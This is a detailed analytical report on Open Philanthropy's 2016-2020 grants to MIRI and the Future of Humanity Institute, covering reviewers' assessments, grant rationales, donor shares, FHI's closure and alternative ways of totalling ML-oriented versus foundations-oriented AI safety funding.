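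Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed the remaining result, logical induction, after an in-person presentation, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

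The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on reflective reasoning was an exception, because its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy concluded that the five pieces together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison is unflattering for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year, although the five pieces were only a sample of MIRI's output.

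The advisers were more critical of the research's relevance. They generally didn't believe that solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda was crucial for reducing the risks from AI. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had led Karnofsky to make AI a priority.

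Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano had been thinking about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought he might have a deeper understanding of the problem and of how MIRI could help solve it. His optimism might also have come from having collaborated with MIRI and being used to its way of thinking.

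The panel may also have been biased against MIRI. MIRI pointed out that all four advisers had just co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety research in machine learning. People who had chosen that approach were likely to find MIRI's less promising. But the advisers were also among the few researchers who understood the mathematics and cared about the same risks, so a panel without them would have known less about the subject.

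### MIRI's side of the review

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave a probability for each verdict on each paper. The table shows his predictions for the outside reviewers, taken from *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016), next to the reception each paper got.

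| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Reviewers unexcited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little new, and gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

Soares's predictions were mostly right, and when he was wrong about a verdict, the paper did better than he expected. His worst error was about the second paper. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, but a reviewer found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm the main theorem. The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded it was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

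He also agreed that neither of the first two papers was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to assign probabilities that respects observed patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in π. Soares found it surprising that the simplest methods for achieving the two goals were incompatible. Trying to combine them led to logical induction, which achieves both goals. Most of the reviewers did not know about that result when they judged the two papers.

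MIRI had warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had no time for the long discussions they would need. If this explanation was right, poor reviews were only weak evidence against the work. An accurate forecast doesn't show that the explanation was right, since someone who knew the papers were weak would have predicted much the same.

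Yudkowsky had a more general objection to judging research by its difficulty. In comments that Soares reproduced, he argued that useful safety techniques would probably have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think obvious once they were explained. He took hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. This is a reasonable account of how some basic science develops, but it gave Open Philanthropy little basis for judging MIRI's research, because important simple results can look very much like trivial ones.

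One adviser gave an example of research they would have preferred. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation. The estimates are systematically too high because the program keeps picking the highest of several uncertain numbers, which is often an overestimate. A correction called double Q-learning had improved the performance of modern systems. The adviser thought a similar bias could make a reasoning system overconfident, and that this kind of correction was more promising than proofs about what a system would do given unlimited time.

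Soares replied that this was good research, but that machine-learning researchers were already well placed to do it, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. He attributed most of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about making advanced AI safe without a firmer theory, and to its belief that basic research was more likely than the advisers thought to change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Someone who shares both views has good reason to fund MIRI even if its early papers are unimpressive, and a review of five papers could not show whether either view was correct.

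### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of its funding gap and hire four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected this option mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations.

MIRI had room for more funding. It held $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, but Soares said he would keep spending extra time on fundraising until MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. Such a budget would pay for nine core and four to eight supporting researchers. He wanted to put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and had $5 million in mind.

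Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 because that sum best signalled its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It expected to recommend similar amounts for some of the better academic researchers in the field, but said that MIRI's research alone was not necessarily worth as much as theirs.

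Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI concerned the research. If the reviewers were wrong, the loss from not funding MIRI could be large, since traditional funders were unlikely to fund it. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how those approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with agent foundations. MIRI had written about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review, and part of the grant was compensation for that time. Open Philanthropy also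 thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might produce better work than the old one. Counting grants by organisation classes the whole $500,000 as foundations-oriented, although Open Philanthropy gave some of it for past work and some because of the machine-learning agenda.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of safety, or afraid of being associated with it. It considered this a serious fault because it wanted to bring those researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but warned that it was unlikely to continue renewals beyond two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

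### The 2017 renewal

The October 2017 renewal was worth $1.25 million a year, close to the option Open Philanthropy had turned down the year before. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase.

One reason for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said they were interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning and were highly rated by at least one of its close advisers. In 2016 it had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

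The anonymous review filled the most important gap in the original investigation, although a single review seems thin support for multiplying a grant by two and a half. No outside expert had assessed logical induction in 2016, and MIRI considered it more impressive than its earlier work.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that accepts long odds can support work on that basis. For example, a project with a one in twenty chance of being worth $100 million, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $5 million on average, even though it will probably fail.

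The other reason Open Philanthropy gave more in 2017 was that it worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would have stood out. By October 2017 it had given $30 million to OpenAI and funded machine-learning researchers at Stanford and in Montreal. Its spending on ML-oriented groups made it easier to give more to MIRI, which suggests that the two kinds of group were not simply competing for a fixed sum.

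Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, because losing its main funder would then put the organisation in trouble. The size of the award therefore reflected MIRI's success with other donors as well as Open Philanthropy's opinion of its research.

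### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

Open Philanthropy let a committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the grantees set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 awards. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes this as an experiment for several of the funder's largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available.

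Members read the organisations' submissions and met to discuss questions such as room for more funding. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to get the final amounts.

Averaging can produce a different result from a majority vote. If three members propose $1 million, $2 million and $6 million for the same organisation, it gets $3 million, although two of the three wanted to give it less. A member who thinks very highly of an organisation can raise its grant without persuading anyone else. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgement, and it probably helped an organisation like MIRI, which well-informed people disagreed about. The final amount does not show whether most members liked MIRI or a few liked it very much.

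Open Philanthropy said it needed a committee because it had found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get, and particularly hard to understand each one well enough to oversee it properly. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. Donors would have made this mistake if they copied its later grants to MIRI on the assumption that it had repeated the 2016 review.

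Open Philanthropy's account of the 2019 award, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, briefly explains the decision. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and the committee's combined judgements determined the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the $7.7 million in 2020. Neither account presents the stronger case for the research that Open Philanthropy said in 2016 it would need to see. The committee may have had such a case, since its members could discuss material that MIRI did not publish, but outsiders cannot verify this.

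The committee also changed which organisations MIRI was competing with for grants. Open Philanthropy recorded that the committee decided on $4,146,795 in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole. Because members were comparing MIRI with organisations of that kind, a large award is evidence that they thought well of MIRI but poor evidence that they preferred foundations-oriented research to machine learning.

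### Ben Delo and the missing $1.46 million

Open Philanthropy's database lists the 2020 award as $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry for the same grant lists $6,243,750.

Good Ventures lists exactly $1,460,000 less for the award than Open Philanthropy does, evidently because it recorded only its own part. MIRI announced that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a new partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Delo had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing global catastrophic risks. For the 2017 and 2019 awards, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list the same amounts.

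Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership. In an update to its announcement, MIRI reported that the grant stayed the same size because other funders supplied the money, but it did not name them or explain the decision. The right figure for MIRI's funding is therefore $7,703,750, and a count that uses only Good Ventures' database misses 19% of the largest grant MIRI had ever received.

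### Other donors

MIRI had relied on donations for years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. In 2016 Blake Borgeson gave it $300,000. The $500,000 from Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest grant up to then and its second-largest contribution of any kind.

Cryptocurrency donations and $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy were the two major boosts to MIRI's finances in 2017, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The two were probably connected, because Open Philanthropy expected half of MIRI's budget to come from elsewhere, and the cryptocurrency donations would have helped MIRI raise that half.

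Smaller donors remained important. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2018 raised $946,981 from 345 people and organisations (MIRI, 2018). The average was about $2,700, although a few large gifts could account for much of the total. The fundraiser passed its first target of $500,000 but not its second, $1.2 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn helped finance, gave MIRI $903,000 in 2020, including $563,000 announced in December, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Tallinn also gave to MIRI directly, so adding a separate estimate of his gifts to this total could count some of the money twice.

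The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which also supported CHAI, gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020. MIRI had expected $600,000 and had included that amount in its estimate of its reserves. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, gave $100,000. MIRI put its 2020 income from everyone except Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at about $1.1 million. If that includes these two grants, the remaining donors in that group gave about $700,000.

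### Income, spending and Open Philanthropy's share

MIRI's income was $1.6 million in 2015, the year before Open Philanthropy began to support it. It rose to $2.29 million in 2016 and about $6.4 million in 2020. Spending grew faster, from $1.75 million in 2016 to just over $7.4 million in 2020.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Open Philanthropy's general support | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
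| 2016 | $1.75 million | $0.5 million | 29% |
| 2017 | $2.25 million (forecast) | $1.25 million | 56% |
| 2018 | $3.35 million (estimate) | $1.25 million | 37% |
| 2019 | $5.0 million (estimate) | $2.84 million | 57% |
| 2020 | $7.4 million | $4.38 million | 59% |
| Total | $19.75 million | $10.22 million | 52% |

The estimates of MIRI's spending in 2018 and 2019 assume that it grew at a constant rate of 49% a year between the 2017 forecast and 2020. The true figures could easily be half a million dollars higher or lower.

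The support column also involves some inference. It places the three instalments of the 2017 award in 2017, 2018 and 2019, because MIRI did not include one when it added up Open Philanthropy's support for 2020. For the 2019 award, MIRI expected about $1.06 million in 2020 as the "second half", although half of $2,652,500 is $1.33 million. The likeliest explanation is that the original award was about $2.1 million and that Open Philanthropy paid the roughly $500,000 it added in November 2019 immediately. The $4.38 million for 2020 is MIRI's own average for 2020 and 2021, which it calculated by adding the new award to the $1.06 million and dividing by two.

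Open Philanthropy paid for about half of MIRI's work over the five years, as it had intended, but its share of MIRI's income rose from 22% in 2016 to 69% in 2020. When Open Philanthropy awarded the 2020 grant, MIRI expected the grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for the next two years. By then, foundations-oriented research depended much more on Open Philanthropy's decisions than it had in 2016, when MIRI could have stayed the same size without Open Philanthropy's funding.

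### MIRI's accounts of what the money bought

In November 2018, Soares described MIRI's product as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was that even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about adding 8 to infinity, whereas a modern student can learn concepts that remove the confusion. He thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a goal.

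By this standard, MIRI's results included logical induction, several theories of how an agent should make decisions, and an explanation of how different programs could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Soares valued logical induction because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He did not claim that engineers could use any of these results. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had mostly asked how hard the results were and whether they would reduce the risks, so MIRI could consider a paper a success even if the reviewers thought it unimportant.

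MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares believed that the research directions it began in 2017 could also make use of good engineers from many backgrounds, which meant that MIRI could use a larger budget. According to MIRI, it set out to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by the time of its 2018 fundraiser.

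By 2018, better funding had also made it easier for MIRI to keep most of its results private. Soares said that MIRI had not done this years earlier partly because it would have hurt fundraising. He argued that a better theory of how to build safe systems might also help people build more powerful ones, as probability theory had contributed to machine learning, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would have this effect. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

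Two years later, Soares reported that the main project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Progress towards an alternative to gradient descent had been too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. In December 2019, MIRI had called progress "steady" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results, so there was some public warning before Open Philanthropy made its largest award to MIRI two months later.

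This admission is more credible than a claim of success because MIRI had a financial incentive to sound optimistic. It also supports part of the 2016 review, but only loosely, because the reviewers had assessed the older agenda and not the work that failed. The project had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. If it took half of all spending from 2017 to 2020, it cost about $9 million.

The rest of the money paid for several other lines of work, some of them public. MIRI thought its most interesting public results of 2020 were Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, compared 11 proposals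 for building safe advanced AI, most of which started from machine learning. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee there, giving a personal opinion, still thought the agent foundations team had been an excellent use of money.

After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives and expected their next projects to be unlike the approaches popular elsewhere, including at the ML-oriented groups. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old project and others began new experiments. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

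## Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) $16.9 million, more than it gave MIRI or CHAI but less than it gave OpenAI. Most of the money was for AI policy, biosecurity and the training of young researchers. Technical AI safety research, whether machine-learning-oriented or foundations-oriented, probably received less than a quarter, so most of FHI's total doesn't count as funding for either approach.

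| Award date | Award | Purpose | Term | Part falling in 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | A biosecurity researcher | Not stated | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Reserves and junior staff | Not stated | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | 3 years | $10,209,008 |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral positions | Not stated | $939,263 |
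| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | Not stated | $1,586,224 |
| Total | $16,887,374 | | | $14,845,572 |

Counting the full value of awards with no stated term probably overstates funding for the period, since a doctorate takes several years and the scholars had two-year posts. Without the two 2020 awards, the total would be $12.3 million.

### What the awards were for

The 2016 grant of £88,922 let FHI hire Piers Millett, who had more than a decade of experience with the Biological Weapons Convention. Open Philanthropy considered this grant part of its larger 2017 grant, which came later for logistical reasons, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017).

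In 2017 FHI's income and spending were each about £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants, which arrive in large, irregular amounts. FHI had only £327,000 that it could spend freely, enough for about four months. Open Philanthropy expected it to put £1 million of the new £1,620,452 grant, more than 60%, into reserves, which would then cover about 16 months. FHI could then hire without waiting for a grant decision and keep researchers on between grants. The remaining £620,000 was for new junior staff.

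The 2018 award was far larger. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* calls it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million of a possible £13.4 million at the start and made the rest depend on hiring. By January 2021, when it last updated the amount, it had committed $12.25 million. At the exchange rates it used for its other grants to FHI, $1.22 to $1.30 to the pound, that is £9.4 million to £10 million, which left at least a quarter of the maximum uncommitted.

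One of the three largest parts of the package paid for the Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's earliest researchers, explains in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that many job applicants had seemed too narrow and too uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. The other two paid for biosecurity researchers and for the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had joined FHI to set up in 2017. The program studied how people might govern the development and use of powerful AI, on the view that a technical solution to safety would not be enough if nobody put it into practice. The donation also paid for up to eight graduate students.

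In 2020, Open Philanthropy continued to fund young researchers at the institute. *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* covers posts for DPhil (doctoral) students at Oxford. *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* covers two grants to hire future scholars. The committee that determined MIRI's 2020 award also set the amounts of these grants.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons and reservations

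Open Philanthropy published its full reasoning only for the 2016 and 2017 grants, which make up $2.1 million of the $16.9 million. Nick Beckstead, who investigated them, considered Bostrom an especially original thinker and his book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI so far. He hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also admired the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's other researchers. Beckstead knew the institute well, having written a report for it with Bostrom and others in 2014.

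FHI was also working with DeepMind on technical safety, which Open Philanthropy valued because it considered DeepMind one of the leading developers of AI. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a record comparable to FHI's on strategic questions about AI. FHI could use the money immediately, when Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority but had found few grants ready to make.

Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether extra money would achieve much. Bostrom seemed to produce a substantial part of FHI's most important work, but his own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. If he accounted for half of the institute's value, doubling everything else would raise the total by only half. Open Philanthropy also suspected that junior researchers would choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more supervision.

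FHI had little policy experience, and Open Philanthropy thought FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited. This could make its writing on those subjects less credible or lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy expected recent hires to help and was pleased that some had backgrounds in machine learning.

Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy made an award about six times as large. The short public description does not explain what had happened to the doubt about extra money, but the largest parts of the package suggest an answer. They paid for people other than Bostrom, in teams with their own leaders or specialities, and strengthened FHI in policy, biosecurity and the development of junior staff, where Open Philanthropy had seen weaknesses.

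When Open Philanthropy discussed FHI's technical ability, it wanted FHI to know more about machine learning. None of its published reasons for the grants concerns the mathematics of reasoning and agency. The grants are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy valued foundations-oriented research, even though many people group FHI with MIRI because the two organisations made up most of the early field.

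### How much paid for technical safety research

In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute listed four research themes: macrostrategy, AI safety, AI strategy and biosecurity. Only AI safety, by which it meant computer science techniques for building safer systems, was technical safety research. Dividing the money equally among the themes would give AI safety a quarter.

The real share was probably lower. Part of the 2017 grant helped pay for the Governance of AI Program, which later became FHI's largest team. The 2018 award included technical safety, but not as one of its three largest parts, so technical safety could not have been more than a quarter of the award, or $3.1 million.

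Some of the training money could have raised the share, because scholars and doctoral students were free to work on technical safety. But the students came from almost every part of the university, including law, zoology, clinical medicine and computer science.

A lower estimate requires guessing what share of the staff worked on technical safety. FHI had about 40 people at its peak, so if four of them did, that was 10%. Applying a range of 10% to 25% to all the awards except the 2016 biosecurity grant gives $1.7 million to $4.2 million, of which $1.5 million to $3.7 million falls within 2016–2020.

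These figures are rough. The true amount could be higher if many scholars and students chose technical work, or lower if FHI had trouble hiring technical staff. AI Impacts' estimate of early spending at FHI does not help, because it counts strategy as AI safety. A list of the people paid from the grants and their research topics would settle the question better than the institute's accounts, which would show salaries but not what each person studied.

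Dividing FHI's technical work into ML-oriented and foundations-oriented research is harder still. Its machine-learning team, led by Owain Evans, did ML-oriented research on how to learn human values from behaviour and how a person could stop a program from doing something dangerous while it learned. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired to work on technical safety in 2011, studied "utility indifference", which means designing an agent's goals so that it meets them equally well whether or not a particular event happens. An agent indifferent to being switched off has no reason to prevent it. This work is closer to foundations research because it does not depend on how the agent is built.

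Armstrong worked with both foundations-oriented and machine-learning-oriented researchers. He wrote a 2015 paper with MIRI's researchers on corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, and a 2016 paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning agent safely. The two papers address closely related problems, but a count by research agenda could easily put them in different categories because of their co-authors.

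FHI also published Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that a collection of specialised services could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the risks, so people would often have little need for a single AI agent with its own goals. Sandberg presents this as a criticism of the focus on agents in much AI safety research. Counting FHI as foundations-oriented therefore means including work that questioned how useful a theory of agents would be.

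### Other funders

Open Philanthropy eventually became FHI's most important funder, but it made its first grant to the institute more than ten years after FHI was founded. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the original funding was enough for a few people for three years. It came from what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supported FHI until 2015. Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the school, 20% to private donors, and 20% to Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to understand the risk of many insurers relying on the same models. The sums he lists for these sources total about £4.4 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy committed in its 2018 award.

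When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, FHI's other funders were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. FHI researchers had received $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 grant round. Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded that round, so adding the full $1.8 million to Open Philanthropy's awards could double-count a little of it. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* names Musk among FHI's funders, possibly because he helped fund that round.

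The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions may not be enough guidance. The project was neither ML-oriented safety research nor a study of how to build safe agents. The FLI and European grants totaled about $4 million, roughly a quarter of what Open Philanthropy awarded.

Both the source and the amount of FHI's funding affected its research. In FHI's early years, researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects because academic funders would pay for them. Open Philanthropy's general support reduced that pressure. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum, which supports the decision to put so much of the 2017 grant into reserves.

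### Unspent money and closure

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, when staff were fitting desks into every available space, but it left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. He puts the grant at £13.3 million, so some of the unspent money may be the part that Open Philanthropy never committed. The rest would make FHI's actual spending lower than the $12.25 million commitment. If a third of the commitment went unspent, for example, the award paid for only about $8.2 million of work.

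In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Open Philanthropy made another award through the university in 2021, so the fundraising freeze cannot have stopped every grant. Open Philanthropy sent a later $400,000 grant for FHI's administrative and operating costs through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK instead. The hiring freeze makes it especially doubtful that FHI quickly spent the May 2020 grants for future scholars.

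University administration was also an obstacle. FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Open Philanthropy did not list university administration among its reservations in March 2017, but four months later it gave the difficulty of spending money flexibly at universities as a reason to support CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

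Sandberg was an insider and acknowledges that his account is biased, so the faculty might explain the dispute differently. He accepts that FHI was partly to blame because it put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Open Philanthropy had anticipated part of the last problem in its 2017 concern about supervision.

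The Governance of AI Program left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Other senior researchers and most of the junior ones also left, and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

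## Adding up the two sides under different rules

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded $82.6 million to the groups in the comparison, 36% of it in a single grant to OpenAI. The table lists each award, in millions of dollars, under the year Open Philanthropy made it.

| Recipient | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 30.00 | – | – | – | 30.00 |
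| CHAI | 5.56 | – | – | 0.20 | – | 5.76 |
| BERI, for work with CHAI | – | 0.40 | – | 0.96 | – | 1.36 |
| Other university groups and students | – | 5.21 | 2.55 | 3.44 | 2.82 | 14.02 |
| MIRI | 0.50 | 3.75 | – | 2.65 | 7.70 | 14.61 |
| FHI | 0.12 | 2.00 | 12.25 | – | 2.53 | 16.89 |
| Total | 6.17 | 41.36 | 14.80 | 7.24 | 13.05 | 82.63 |

The table leaves out MIRI's $150,000 retraining grant and the grants to Ought, for which Open Philanthropy lists $1 million in 2019. Including them would not change which side leads in any of the five-year award comparisons below.

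### Twelve comparisons from the same awards

If funding is sorted by organisation, the ML-oriented side received $35.8 million, from OpenAI ($30.0 million) and CHAI ($5.8 million). The foundations-oriented side received $31.5 million, from MIRI ($14.6 million) and FHI ($16.9 million). The ML-oriented total is $4.3 million, or 14%, higher, so the two sides look roughly balanced.

The balance depends on whether FHI is included. Without it, the ML-oriented side leads by $35.8 million to $14.6 million. Without FHI or OpenAI, MIRI leads CHAI by $14.6 million to $5.8 million. If FHI is excluded and OpenAI's $30 million grant is counted only at OpenAI's estimated 2016 safety share of 4%, the grant contributes $1.2 million and MIRI leads the ML-oriented side by $14.6 million to $7.0 million.

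The next table gives every combination, in millions of dollars. The wide count adds a total of $15.4 million for BERI's work with CHAI and the other university groups and students.

| Share of OpenAI grant counted | FHI counted? | Foundations-oriented | OpenAI and CHAI | Leader | Wide ML-oriented count | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 14.6 | 35.8 | ML, 2.4 to 1 | 51.1 | ML, 3.5 to 1 |
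| All | Yes | 31.5 | 35.8 | ML, 1.1 to 1 | 51.1 | ML, 1.6 to 1 |
| 4% | No | 14.6 | 7.0 | Foundations, 2.1 to 1 | 22.3 | ML, 1.5 to 1 |
| 4% | Yes | 31.5 | 7.0 | Foundations, 4.5 to 1 | 22.3 | Foundations, 1.4 to 1 |
| None | No | 14.6 | 5.8 | Foundations, 2.5 to 1 | 21.1 | ML, 1.4 to 1 |
| None | Yes | 31.5 | 5.8 | Foundations, 5.5 to 1 | 21.1 | Foundations, 1.5 to 1 |

Each side leads in six of the twelve comparisons. Adding the university grants changes which side leads in two rows, where FHI is absent and OpenAI counts for little or nothing. The grants to PhD students and to professors such as Liang and Bengio cause this change. BERI's money alone would not, since it raises CHAI's total only to $7.1 million.

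The wide count is better for comparing how much money each approach received, because a professor's project on robust machine learning is ML-oriented safety research whether or not the professor belongs to CHAI. But it may overstate the university groups' 1.4 to 1 lead over MIRI, because it includes $5.9 million for three classes of Open Philanthropy fellows, some of whom worked on subjects with no clear link to safety. Without the fellowships, the university groups received $15.3 million and MIRI received $14.6 million.

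### How much of the OpenAI grant has to count

The 4% figure comes from a guess about one or two researchers in the year before the grant, so it is useful to know how high the true figure would have to be to close the gap between the two sides. CHAI received $8.9 million less than MIRI. OpenAI's $30 million grant closes that gap if about 30% of it (8.9 ÷ 30) counts as safety funding. If FHI's full total is added to MIRI's side, the required share rises to 86%. In the wide count, the required share is 35% with FHI and zero without it.

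*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an Open Philanthropy staff member's guesses of how much of each grant supported AI governance. The guess for the OpenAI grant was between 35% and 90%. That leaves 10% to 65%, or $3 million to $19.5 million, for everything else OpenAI did, including work on making AI more capable.

The 30% threshold falls inside this range. At the low end, OpenAI and CHAI received $8.8 million for work other than governance, well below MIRI's total, and at the high end $25.3 million, well above it. The estimate is very loose. The 35% and 90% cutoffs were convenient boundaries for sorting grants, and the staff member described the fractions as "just guesses". Even so, the estimate makes it hard to defend counting the whole $30 million as money for ML-oriented technical research.

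### Treating OpenAI and FHI alike

The row in which FHI and MIRI lead by $31.5 million to $7.0 million counts only the safety research in OpenAI's grant but includes biosecurity, policy and training in FHI's. A consistent count would include only technical safety research in both.

For FHI, that was probably 10% to 25% of its awards apart from the biosecurity grant, or $1.7 million to $4.2 million. Counting all of it as foundations-oriented favors that side, because Owain Evans's team worked on machine learning. On that assumption, MIRI and FHI together have $16.3 million to $18.8 million. The wide ML-oriented count, with OpenAI at 4%, is $22.3 million, which is 19% to 37% more.

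This is the fairest of the award totals as a measure of money for technical research, and it puts the ML-oriented side only modestly ahead. Removing the fellowships lowers that side's total to $16.5 million, the bottom of the range for MIRI and FHI. A larger safety share at OpenAI would restore the lead. At 10%, for example, the grant would contribute $3 million, and the ML-oriented total without fellowships would be $18.3 million.

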